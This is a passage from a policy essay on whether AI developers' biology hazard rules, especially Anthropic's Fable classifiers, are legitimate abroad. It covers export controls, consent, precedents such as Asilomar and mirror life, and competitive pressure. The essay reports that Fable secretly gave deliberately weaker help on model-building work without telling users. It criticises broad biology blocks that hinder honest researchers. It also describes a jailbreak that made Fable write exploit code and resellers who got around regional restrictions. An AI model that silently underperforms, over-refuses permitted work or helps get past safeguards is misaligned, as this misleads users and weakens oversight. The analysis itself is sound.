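Anthropic has been more specific about security than about biology. For security, it has announced who qualifies for each tier and how long a decision should take, from a few days to a few weeks. In biology, for example, it told applicants for its rare-disease grants that projects likely to trigger the classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". Applicants who don't know the criteria can't tell whether a rejection was a mistake, so appeals won't be useful until the criteria are published. NTI's framework is less help here because it leaves decisions to the "good-faith judgments" of whoever makes them.

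Other people could make some of those judgements. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that companies rely on research institutions, which already vet their staff through hiring, training and ethics review. The virologist's university would vouch for her, and she could take up a refusal with people she knows, under Indonesian rules. This would do more for the rule's standing abroad than another online form from an American company, though it wouldn't help a scientist whose institution the company doesn't know. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and approve such people manually in the meantime. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants its planned AI system to be accessible to responsible users worldwide, under clear criteria that it sets in advance.

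### Figures that would settle it

Much of this disagreement is about facts the developers hold. They could publish how often their classifiers block biology requests, by country and by field. For vetted access, they could publish the number of applications, approval rates, decision times and the number of successful appeals, broken down the same way. Where a country has only a handful of virologists, they could group it with its neighbours so that individuals can't be identified.

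If laboratories in Jakarta won approval about as often and as quickly as laboratories in Boston, the block would mean little more than paperwork for the Jakarta laboratories, and the developers' third reply would be a good one. If nearly all approvals went to American companies, the rule would mainly limit people who couldn't get around it and had no part in writing it. The number of applications matters as much as the share approved, since people who expect a rejection may never apply.

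Outsiders can collect a little of this evidence. Neither *RefusalBench* nor *BioSecBench-Refusal* compared users in different countries, but researchers could send the same prompts from accounts in Indonesia, France and the United States and see whether the filters treat them alike. They could also arrange for real laboratories of similar quality in these countries to submit matched applications for vetted access. This would be slower but more informative, because equal treatment by the filters does little for a virologist whose application goes unanswered.

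## Did other countries adopt the rule, or merely receive it?

Britain rewrote the American containment rules before using them, and the Chinese suppliers in the IGSC signed a protocol that they could have ignored. In the H5N1 dispute, two journals accepted an American board's advice only on a condition they set. In each case, the people asked to adopt a restraint that others had proposed could decide whether to accept it and could ask for changes first.

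A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, so its rules can change abroad without this step. When Anthropic changes Fable's classifiers, the change reaches Lyon and Jakarta on the same day. On 1 July 2026, users everywhere got a new cybersecurity classifier, and no foreign ministry had to approve it first. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one.

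People who cite Asilomar can argue that if the reasons for the rule are good, foreign governments will eventually write similar ones, as they did after 1975. Those who prefer the comparison with DNA suppliers think governments have nothing to adopt, because each customer accepts the seller's terms by buying. The critics of Asilomar and those who object on behalf of Jakarta would both answer that a country has merely received a rule if nobody there could refuse or amend it.

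Imposing a rule everywhere at once has a practical advantage. A buyer can still find a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders, partly because countries have moved at different speeds. A classifier on a hosted model applies to that model's users in every country at the same time. This is a good reason to want a uniform rule, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should write it.

### Does using a model count as consent?

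John Locke argued in 1689 that anyone who benefits from a government's territory, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on the ship, though others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left.

The researcher in Lyon is much better off than Hume's passenger. She opened her account herself, Fable notifies her when it passes her question on, and she can try another company's model. Her continued use is some evidence that she finds the rule tolerable. It would be stronger evidence if she could accept the block on toxins and decline the one on virus shells, but Anthropic offers the model only with the whole rule.

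She can also consent only for herself. French patients who have never heard of Fable may wait longer for a gene therapy if the rule is too strict, and they share the risk of an engineered virus with everyone else if it is too loose. Nobody can infer their agreement from use, because they haven't used the model.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies six tests from political theory to ways of governing AI, from oversight of sentencing software in American courts to AI laboratories' voluntary commitments. Two of the tests are useful here, and neither depends on how many people use the product. Legitimacy requires public reasons that people subject to a decision could reasonably accept. Non-domination requires that people be able in practice to challenge, review and override decisions that affect them.

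Anthropic's biology rule does fairly well on legitimacy in this sense, since the company has published its reasons and a biologist could accept many of them. It does badly on non-domination, because she can send feedback but neither she nor her government can override the rule. Established institutions also have trouble with these two tests. Across the six cases, Rost found legitimacy and non-domination under strain more consistently than the ability to correct or halt a system. However, he devised the framework and did all the ratings himself, and he offers the pattern only as a hypothesis.

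### Americans first

People abroad could not accept the terms of vetted access until a company let them apply. In April 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind to American organisations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*, one early evaluation involved Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company that designs the same kind of virus shell as the researcher in Lyon. The best of the model's ten attempts at predicting what unpublished RNA sequences do ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. The Lyon researcher could not apply to use the model, whatever her purpose, though a competitor in Boston could.

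OpenAI opened the model to other countries later in the year, and its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* lists the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk among the users. OpenAI also began offering a workspace it manages to qualified organisations without an enterprise account, which should help smaller institutes. Foreign organisations had to meet essentially the same conditions that OpenAI had set for American ones in April, though the initial country limit may have been only a way to keep the trial small.

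Anthropic also limited its Project Glasswing to American participants at first. The project gives selected organisations early access to Mythos models so that they can find and fix weaknesses in software. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, recalls foreign diplomats' frustration at the restriction. On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get Mythos Preview, an earlier model, if they met its security requirements, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026). Ten days later the US government took over the decision about foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

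### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

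The letter cited national security but gave no specific details, Anthropic complained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that made Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the exploit code. If these results are right, the order kept very little from anyone in China.

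Officials saw it differently. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that one official told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate. US authorities also reportedly worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

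The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, but the administration did not reveal how it chose them, according to DW. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI faced similar oversight, wrote that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

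The dispute was about computer security, not biology, but the researcher in Lyon lost all access to Fable for more than two weeks because of her nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. If they adopt such controls, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and American customers would have less reason to complain.

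### Whose authority stands behind the rule

After June it is hard to describe Fable's safeguards as purely Anthropic's. The company trained the new cybersecurity classifier while working closely with the government. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it before Fable returned. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised to:

- give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release
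- notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- show them its reports on threats before publication
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work with the government and other developers on a common voluntary standard

According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Foreign users therefore got a classifier that an American company had revised to satisfy American officials, who had no duty to consider French or Indonesian interests.

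Even so, the biology rule is not American law. Anthropic wrote it before the order and revised it in August with experts it chose. The government showed in June that it has a veto, so Anthropic may decide what its models withhold unless Washington objects strongly enough to stop it. Other governments can block a model on their own territory, as Italy briefly did with ChatGPT in 2023 over privacy, but Anthropic switched Fable off worldwide because of a letter from Washington.

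Whether this veto makes the rule more legitimate depends on where one lives, since Americans can at least vote on the government that holds it. DNA suppliers also rely on governments, but their lists draw on those of the Australia Group, which includes France. Anthropic's partner in its biology access programme is the US government, which had just treated a French gene therapist as a security risk.

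When Anthropic objected to the order, it wrote that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A virologist in Jakarta could ask the same of Anthropic when Fable passes her question to a weaker model, since she gets only a general reason and no hearing. Her complaint would be smaller than Anthropic's, because she has lost a better answer and Anthropic lost a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic has also explained its biology rule at greater length than the government explained its order. But by asking the government for reasons and a fair process, Anthropic has accepted the principle behind her complaint.

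### What foreign politicians objected to

The reaction abroad was quick and mostly hostile. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the episode showed what can happen with overreliance on certain models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off the model while British researchers were studying it and British hospitals were piloting it. Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technological sovereignty at the European Commission, called the cutoff another wake-up call. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere called it "a massive wake-up call", according to BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*.

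Some of them had an interest in saying so. Retailleau was campaigning, and Gomez sells competing models. The European Commission and the Canadian government had both published plans to depend less on foreign technology before the order arrived.

These statements all concern the loss of the whole model, or dependence on a country that could take it away, rather than hazard rules. Carns wanted Fable back, and the version British hospitals had been piloting already blocked most biology. His complaint is therefore weak evidence that he could tolerate the block, as a customer's continued use would be. It is better evidence that he did not think the US government had any right to decide for Britain.

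This distrust may last. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013 when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of foreign internet traffic. The Obama administration later made that surveillance more transparent and added safeguards, but the European Union's highest court still struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry counts some 46 countries that are putting public money into about 135 AI projects. Governments whose projects succeed will be able to write the hazard rules for their own models. They may copy Anthropic's rule, loosen it, or have none, and their choice would be far better evidence of whether they accept the rule than anything they say about Fable.

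### Scientists whom the company does not serve

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in every country, so scientists in some countries have no rule to accept or refuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which life scientists had used Claude for work that could also support biological weapons. The users, or resellers acting for them, had evaded the company's regional restrictions and often disguised who they were or what they were doing. Anthropic banned the accounts. None of the cases involved Fable.

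Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. It described the people involved as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said it did not know whether one project at a military institute was meant for weapons. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

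Caution was reasonable in at least some of these cases, since military involvement and concealment are bad signs. But a regional restriction also stops ordinary civilian scientists, who may be hiding their location only because they could not use Claude otherwise. Trying to use Claude doesn't show that they accept Anthropic's hazard rule. In one case, when Claude refused questions, a reseller sent them to another company's more permissive model.

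Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone can't tell a harmful purpose from a medical one in this kind of work, and that it can safely offer the most advanced biology only to trusted users. This is a strong argument for vetted access, which also makes a person's country and employer matter more. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the findings before publication, wanted to deny such models to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea altogether. The other outside reviewer Volz quotes, Susan Monarez, is also a former US official. A biologist working on vaccines in an excluded country has no say in the rule and can't prove her good intentions under it.

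### Endorsement outside the United States

The European Union has come closest to endorsing hazard rules publicly. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must manage. Its examples of suitable safeguards are filtering inputs and outputs, training models to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. European institutions accepted the code as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, so a developer that blocks help with biological weapons in France is doing broadly what European authorities want.

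Under the code, developers decide how much risk is acceptable, justify that decision to the EU's AI Office and choose their own safeguards. The EU has therefore endorsed having a hazard rule, but not the specific rule that stops the researcher in Lyon from getting an answer. European officials can press a company whose safeguards are too weak, but the code gives the researcher no procedure for complaining that they are too strict.

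Britain made a technical contribution before the launch, when its AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic to look for ways around Fable's safeguards. Its involvement suggests that British officials thought the safeguards worth having. But the testers checked whether people could get past the blocks, and a block that is very hard to get past can still cover the wrong questions. British users got no exception in June despite this help, because the order applied to every foreign national.

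China offers some evidence that others have recognised the same danger. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The committee warned that AI could make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons easier to build, and in the original version it asked developers to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework for developers with red lines for biological and cyber threats. Chinese officials had no need to please Anthropic, and they have their own reasons to fear an epidemic. But the people who wrote these frameworks could read the Western literature, so they had earlier work to draw on.

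Sixteen companies went further in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. They included Zhipu of China, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain how it would stay below them. This resembles BGI's decision to join the IGSC, since foreign companies agreed to the restraint themselves. But they agreed only that each company should have a rule, not to follow a shared protocol as IGSC members do.

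Scientists have mostly endorsed the rule's premise that AI help with biological weapons is a serious risk. The first International AI Safety Report (2025), chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advisers nominated by 30 countries, treated it as one. It recommended no policies, by design, so a biologist can agree with its assessment and still think Fable should answer her question.

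These documents show wide agreement that AI models should not help people make biological weapons. They contain much less evidence of foreign agreement on dual-use research, where Fable's block hinders honest biologists most. Some foreign developers may prefer not to have Anthropic's safeguards. The company accuses seven Chinese laboratories of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models, and says that its safeguards do not carry over to models trained this way. If the accusation is true, those laboratories acquired Claude's abilities without its hazard rule, although they may have added rules of their own.

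### Evidence that would settle it

One sign of adoption would be a foreign public body that asked for a change in what Fable withholds and got it. This is possible with a hosted model. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy after about a month, once it had given users more information and more control over their data. A similar change to a biology rule would be the strongest evidence if it loosened a block, because a developer can add a restriction with little risk to its reputation for safety. If Indonesia's health ministry asked for help with outbreak virology, and Anthropic either changed the classifier or published its reasons for refusing, Indonesia would have had a part in the rule even if its request was refused.

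Developers could make this easier by publishing rules that others can apply without using the product. Anthropic has begun to do so in computer security, where it is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It hopes that this and its work with the US government will offer "the beginnings of a template for effective global coordination". The draft scale covers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A security agency in Jakarta could adopt those criteria now and weight them differently without asking Anthropic. Nobody outside the company can do the same with the biology classifier's constitution unless Anthropic publishes it in full.

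The other good evidence would be similar rules that people reached independently. So far the models don't agree. Weidener and colleagues measured widely different refusal rates among them. Even if the models did agree, the agreement would be ambiguous if some developers had trained their models on the answers of other developers' models.

It would be better to ask panels of biologists and public health officials in France, Indonesia, China and the United States to each read the same few hundred requests and decide which ones a model should answer, without seeing any company's rule. Two panels that each blocked 30% of requests at random would agree on 58% of them (0.3² + 0.7²), so only agreement well above that would suggest shared judgement. If the panels agreed with one another and with Fable on toxins, Anthropic could say that its block there reflects a judgement people reach without seeing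 its rule. If they wanted questions about outbreak virology answered, Anthropic would know that other countries had merely received that part of its rule.

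## Can restraint survive commercial competition?

Suppose Anthropic and the health ministries of France and Indonesia agreed on which virology questions Fable should answer. The agreement would accomplish little if Anthropic abandoned it as soon as a competitor answered every question and took its customers. Many people think the comparison with earlier restraints fails on this point, because Berg and his colleagues had no customers to lose.

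The earlier precedents also involved commercial interests. Stanford University applied for a patent on recombinant DNA during the biologists' moratorium, which supports critics who doubt that the biologists were disinterested. The companies that founded the IGSC all sold DNA, and their example supports those who would trust sellers to police their own sales. If profit separates AI from these precedents, the difference must be in how much a company loses by holding back.

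### A patent application during the moratorium

Some biologists saw the commercial potential of recombinant DNA before most biologists saw its dangers. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the commercial idea to Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student who proposed in 1969 that bacteria carrying the genes of higher organisms could manufacture products such as human hormones. In the summer of 1973, John Morrow, a student in Berg's laboratory, cloned animal DNA in bacteria with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Yi argues that this experiment alarmed biologists and encouraged entrepreneurs at the same time.

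Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's licensing office, heard about Cohen and Boyer's cloning method in the spring of 1974. American law gave inventors a year from disclosure to file, so Stanford filed in November, three months before Asilomar. Both inventors had signed the July letter. According to Reimers (1998), in *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents*, Berg objected that the patent would undercut him as the main spokesman for resuming the research under government guidelines. Stanford proceeded quietly and defended the patent as a way to make others use the technique safely.

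Cohen's motives are hard to establish. In Reimers's account, Cohen confirmed that the technique had commercial potential. But according to GW Law's *Bertram Rowland and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patent*, the patent attorney heard that Cohen had insisted it had none. AI executives' statements are unlikely to establish their motives if historians can't establish Cohen's in 1974, even with archives and interviews.

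Filing the application required no forbidden experiment, so it put little strain on the moratorium. The strain came with the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and the company competed with teams at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In early 1977 UCSF researchers cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the public did not learn of the breach until that autumn.

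Yi cites the breach as evidence that Stanford's patent did not make anyone safer, but Stanford had no patent to enforce until December 1980. The breach is better evidence that competition makes researchers impatient. It also happened at a university bound by NIH's guidelines. Genentech, which NIH could not bind, had the insulin gene synthesized chemically and so avoided the strict containment that NIH required for DNA from human cells. The Harvard team had to take its experiment to a high-containment laboratory in England. The rules survived competition, but the competitors chose their methods partly to get around them.

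Later the patent probably helped, because it gave companies that had no NIH grant to lose a contractual reason to follow NIH's rules. In 1978 NIH let universities keep patenting recombinant DNA inventions from its grants, provided that licensed companies followed its containment standards. Stanford set low fees to encourage wide use and discourage lawsuits. More than 200 companies took licences and paid the two universities over $100 million, according to NHGRI, the US genome research institute. But the rules came from a public agency, and Stanford only had to include them in its licences.

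### What a refused order costs

DNA suppliers had customers from the start, yet in 2009 their industry settled on the stricter of two screening standards. Screening costs money, but refusing a dangerous order loses a supplier only one sale. A competitor that fills the order gains that sale but risks prosecution, so selling dangerous DNA, such as that of smallpox, gives a company no competitive advantage.

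An AI company has more to lose from restraint. Customers buy one subscription for everything, so a biologist who tires of blocked questions may take her programming work elsewhere too. A company that stops training, as OpenAI did for about two weeks in the summer of 2026, risks falling behind in every field.

A commercial interest in safety does not guarantee good conduct either. Homeland Security News Wire gives the example of Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing hid the limitations even though it had a regulator and, as an aircraft maker, a stronger interest in a good safety record than most companies.

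### Giving up mirror life

Mirror life is the closest case to a control, because scientists gave it up when hardly any money was at stake. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror organisms, because immune systems might not fight them off and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Gregory Winter and Jack Szostak and the genome pioneer Craig Venter, according to Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*. The signatories worked in seven countries, including China and the United States.

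Some of the scientists were giving up their own research plans. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a US government grant for mirror-cell research, according to Mint. Most of the group had at first doubted that mirror bacteria posed a major risk.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) recommended that nobody permit or fund research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They asked for no new restrictions on other research into mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

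Work on the organisms appears to have stopped. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as their team knew, all research with that goal had halted. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* later reported that the authors believed the same. Nobody has inspected the laboratories, but a project this large would be hard to hide from the few people able to do it.

The discussion then spread well beyond the original group:

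- In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined in signing an entreaty against creating mirror life, after the anniversary meeting at Asilomar.
- The Institut Pasteur hosted a conference on 12 and 13 June, as recorded in *Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* (2025), and scientists met in Manchester in September.
- Another meeting, co-hosted by universities in Arizona and Nevada, drew more than 125 people, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). Japanese cell researchers held a symposium in Tokyo, which *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes.
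- In June 2026 the subject came up at a health security conference in Kuala Lumpur with delegates from 88 countries and territories, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter from biosecurity organisations. The National University of Singapore co-hosted a further meeting on 28 and 29 September.

Public bodies have followed. In March 2026 scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called the risks of mirror life extraordinarily high, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a global moratorium. The United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms in July. But The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that many of these limits do not cover privately funded work. No company that wants a mirror bacterium has yet tested the restraint.

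### Where the agreement stops

The scientists set their limit close to work that yields useful products. Adamala and colleagues recommended against creating mirror-image organisms partly because they expected limited benefits from them. They did not recommend restricting mirror-image molecules, which already have a market. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one mirror-image amino acid, and a National Academies workshop in September 2025 included a panel on what drives industry to invest in mirror components.

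The main dissenter, Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, works near that line. Since 2016 he has been trying to build a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins. Zhu (2025) agrees that nobody should create dangerous organisms, whether mirror or ordinary, but considers limits on basic research premature because a mirror organism is so far off. He writes that a mirror ribosome would probably speed up drug discovery greatly, and he declares competing interests. He suggests waiting to set limits until somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, which he thinks would still leave time to regulate mirror cells.

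Researchers may reach that checkpoint sooner than he expected. In 2026 a University of Minnesota team reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, though biologists do not count it as alive. Scientists still have not agreed on how far short of a mirror bacterium the limits should begin.

### Five conditions, four cases

Rahul Matthan, the technology lawyer who wrote the Mint column, argues that AI meets none of his five conditions for restraint, and that work on mirror life might have continued if any one of them had been missing. His argument can be checked against the other precedents.

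| Condition | Mirror life | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Gene synthesis | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The field agrees that the harm would be impossible to contain | Mostly met | Not met: most participants at Asilomar thought laboratories could contain it | Met for smallpox, less clearly for other agents | Not met for AI in general, closer for biological weapons |
| No commercial money in the dangerous capability | Met, though companies invest in mirror molecules | Nearly met: a patent application, but no products | Not met: selling DNA is the business | Not met |
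| A community small enough to coordinate | Met | Met | Roughly met in 2009, less so now | Partly met: a few companies lead, but others follow with open-weight models |
| No state staking its position on getting there first | Met, as far as anyone knows | Met in public, though the Soviet Union had a secret weapons programme | Met for supplying dangerous DNA | Not met |
| Pioneers willing to abandon their own work | Met | Met for seven months | Partly met: suppliers give up some orders | Partly met: developers give up some sales and have paused some training |

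The conditions are too strict to be a general test of restraint. The biologists of 1974 paused without agreeing that the harm would be impossible to contain, and DNA suppliers screen orders even though they work for profit. Mirror life is also an imperfect control because it differs from AI in nearly every row of the table, so we can't tell from the success of restraint there how much of the difference comes from money.

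Rivalry between states need not prevent restraint, at least where neither side wants what is being restricted. A joint statement by NTI (2026) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association calls for frameworks against mirror life and reaffirms that such organisms "should never be created". Both bodies are non-governmental, so the statement commits neither government. Still, Chinese and American experts agreed on this while their countries competed over much else.

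AI also does better in the table if the restraint is a narrow hazard rule rather than a pause in development. Mint allows that its test might apply to a few specialised areas, perhaps including AI that designs biology on its own. Few customers want help with toxins, no government is openly racing to offer it to the public, and only a handful of companies make the most capable models. Competition should therefore threaten a ban on weapons help much less than it would threaten a pause in training.

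Dual-use biology, which includes the virus shells that the researcher in Lyon works on, lies between these two. Drug companies will pay for it, OpenAI sells a model for it, and Anthropic has its own laboratory. Restraint begins to cost real money here, as it does with mirror molecules.

### What AI companies did under pressure

Anthropic's record since February 2026 supports both sides. The company accepted some loss of goodwill when it imposed a broad block on biology in June. Joseph Perla, who founded another company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it cut by 75% the price of reusing text that Claude had already processed. It also promised some users roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session,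 having already reduced interventions in biology.

Pressure from customers may have improved the rule or only weakened it. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 harmless biology requests and 100 dangerous ones, a classifier might block 400 of the harmless requests and 95 of the dangerous ones. A better classifier might block only 60 harmless requests and still block 95 dangerous ones. The old classifier with a looser setting might also block 60 harmless requests, but only 80 dangerous ones. Customers would see 85% fewer mistaken blocks either way, but the looser setting would let through 20 dangerous requests instead of five. Anthropic could support its claim of better accuracy by publishing how many dangerous requests each version blocked on the same test.

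Another safeguard in Fable 5 is harder to defend. At launch, the model gave deliberately weaker help with work it classified as developing frontier language models, including attempts to copy its abilities into smaller ones. Unlike the biology fallback, this safeguard gave users no notice. Anthropic had described the practice on page 13 of a 319-page document about the model, according to AI Central's *Grounded*, and developers found it within hours.

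Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases open models, called it "appalling". Within two days, Anthropic apologised for the secrecy, which it called "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to notify users whenever the weaker model answered. It kept the restriction on helping people who might compete with it.

The restriction has a safety argument behind it, since a laboratory can copy Claude's abilities without copying its hazard rules. That argument doesn't explain the secrecy very well. A developer might hide a safeguard to keep attackers from finding a way around it by trial and error, but the same reasoning would apply to biology, where Anthropic chose to notify users from the start.

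The clearest retreat was from a limit on AI development. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. It dropped that unconditional promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

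The argument for making Anthropic's promise to pause conditional on a significant lead is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the most powerful models to less careful ones. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But at most one company can have a significant lead, and in a close race none does, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have promised to pause when competition was fiercest. The biologists' letter of 1974 had no such condition, though its signatories also had less to fear from being second.

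Even so, Anthropic introduced its broadest biology block less than four months after it dropped the pledge. Evidently, a company can become more willing to refuse questions while becoming less willing to stop training, especially when refusing lets it release a model sooner.

### Three motives for the same block

A company may block a question to prevent harm, to avoid being held responsible for harm, or to hinder a rival. These motives often lead to the same rule. A block on toxin design could serve all three if the person asking worked for a competing drug developer.

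A developer's block on dangerous requests prevents less harm when other models will answer them. Let *r* be the share of refused dangerous requests that another developer's model would answer equally well. The block then prevents only 1 − *r* of the harm it would prevent without alternatives. If *r* is 0.9, nine in ten of those requests get answered anyway. A company that mainly wants to prevent harm then has a weaker reason to keep the block, but a strong reason to persuade others to adopt it.

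Such a company would give rivals its classifier methods for free, because each rival that used them would lower *r*. It would hold its own scientists to comparable precautions. When new evidence showed that a topic was harmless, it would open the topic to everyone, competitors included. Anthropic's work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks fits this description.

Fear of liability would not weaken as *r* rose, since victims have little reason to sue a company whose model declined to help. A company that feared liability would focus on harm that a court could trace to its product, and would relax once a customer had signed a contract accepting responsibility. OpenAI's demand that organisations attest to their own internal controls is consistent with this motive, but a company that wanted to prevent misuse would ask for the same thing.

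If Anthropic's aim were to hinder rivals, its restrictions would depend more on who was asking than on how dangerous the question was. It would give vetted access to hospitals and universities but refuse it to competing laboratories with equally good security. It might also lobby for safety laws that only large firms could afford to follow. Fable's restriction on model-building raises this suspicion more than its biology block does. Anthropic could reduce the suspicion by giving access to outside developers who agree to put their own hazard rules on whatever they build.

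Mixed motives are not a reason to reject a rule. The DNA suppliers' fear of prosecution probably did as much for screening as their good intentions, and it lasts when managers change. But if Anthropic blocks a question from a virologist in Jakarta, the motive matters to her because it helps her predict when the rule will change. Evidence about her work should eventually help her if the rule is meant to prevent harm, but not if it is meant to protect a future drug business.

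### When a rival does not follow

Companies could reduce competitive pressure by agreeing on a common rule, as the DNA suppliers did, but competitors who agree on what not to sell may break competition law. GCBR Organization Updates reports that Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, gave the US Federal Trade Commission recommendations on revising antitrust policy so that AI companies can address biological risks. A narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about dangerous requests would be easier to justify than a general one, which companies could use to keep out newcomers.

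Without an agreement, the best evidence that restraint can survive competition would be a company keeping a rule at a measurable loss after a rival declined to follow it. Suppose a competitor releases a model as good as Fable at biology, without the block. Anthropic could compare cancellations among biology customers with those among customers the block hardly affects, such as law firms. If cancellations rose from 4% to 10% among biology customers and from 4% to 5% among law firms, Anthropic would be losing roughly 5% of its biology customers because of the rule. An auditor could confirm the figures without publishing anyone's name.

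If the company kept the block for a year at that price, it would be hard to argue that the rule was good for business, but the company might still have been acting out of fear of lawsuits. To tell that fear from a wish to prevent harm, one would have to check whether the company also blocked dangers that nobody could trace to it.

Anthropic could drop the block in good faith. If the rival's model gave every attacker the same help, the block would burden honest biologists for almost no benefit. Anthropic should then show the public its evidence that the help was available elsewhere, and explain why it loosened this rule instead of pressing the rival to adopt it.

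Anthropic's restraint has not yet faced this test. The company still blocked most biology research tasks in November, even though other models refuse far fewer biology questions, and that counts somewhat in its favour. But virologists are a tiny part of its market, and customers who value Fable's other abilities may put up with the block. Anthropic has already said what it would do about training if it lost its lead. It could also say now what it would do about the biology block in that case, so that users could see whether it kept its word.

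## Can outsiders check the rule, and does it reduce the danger?

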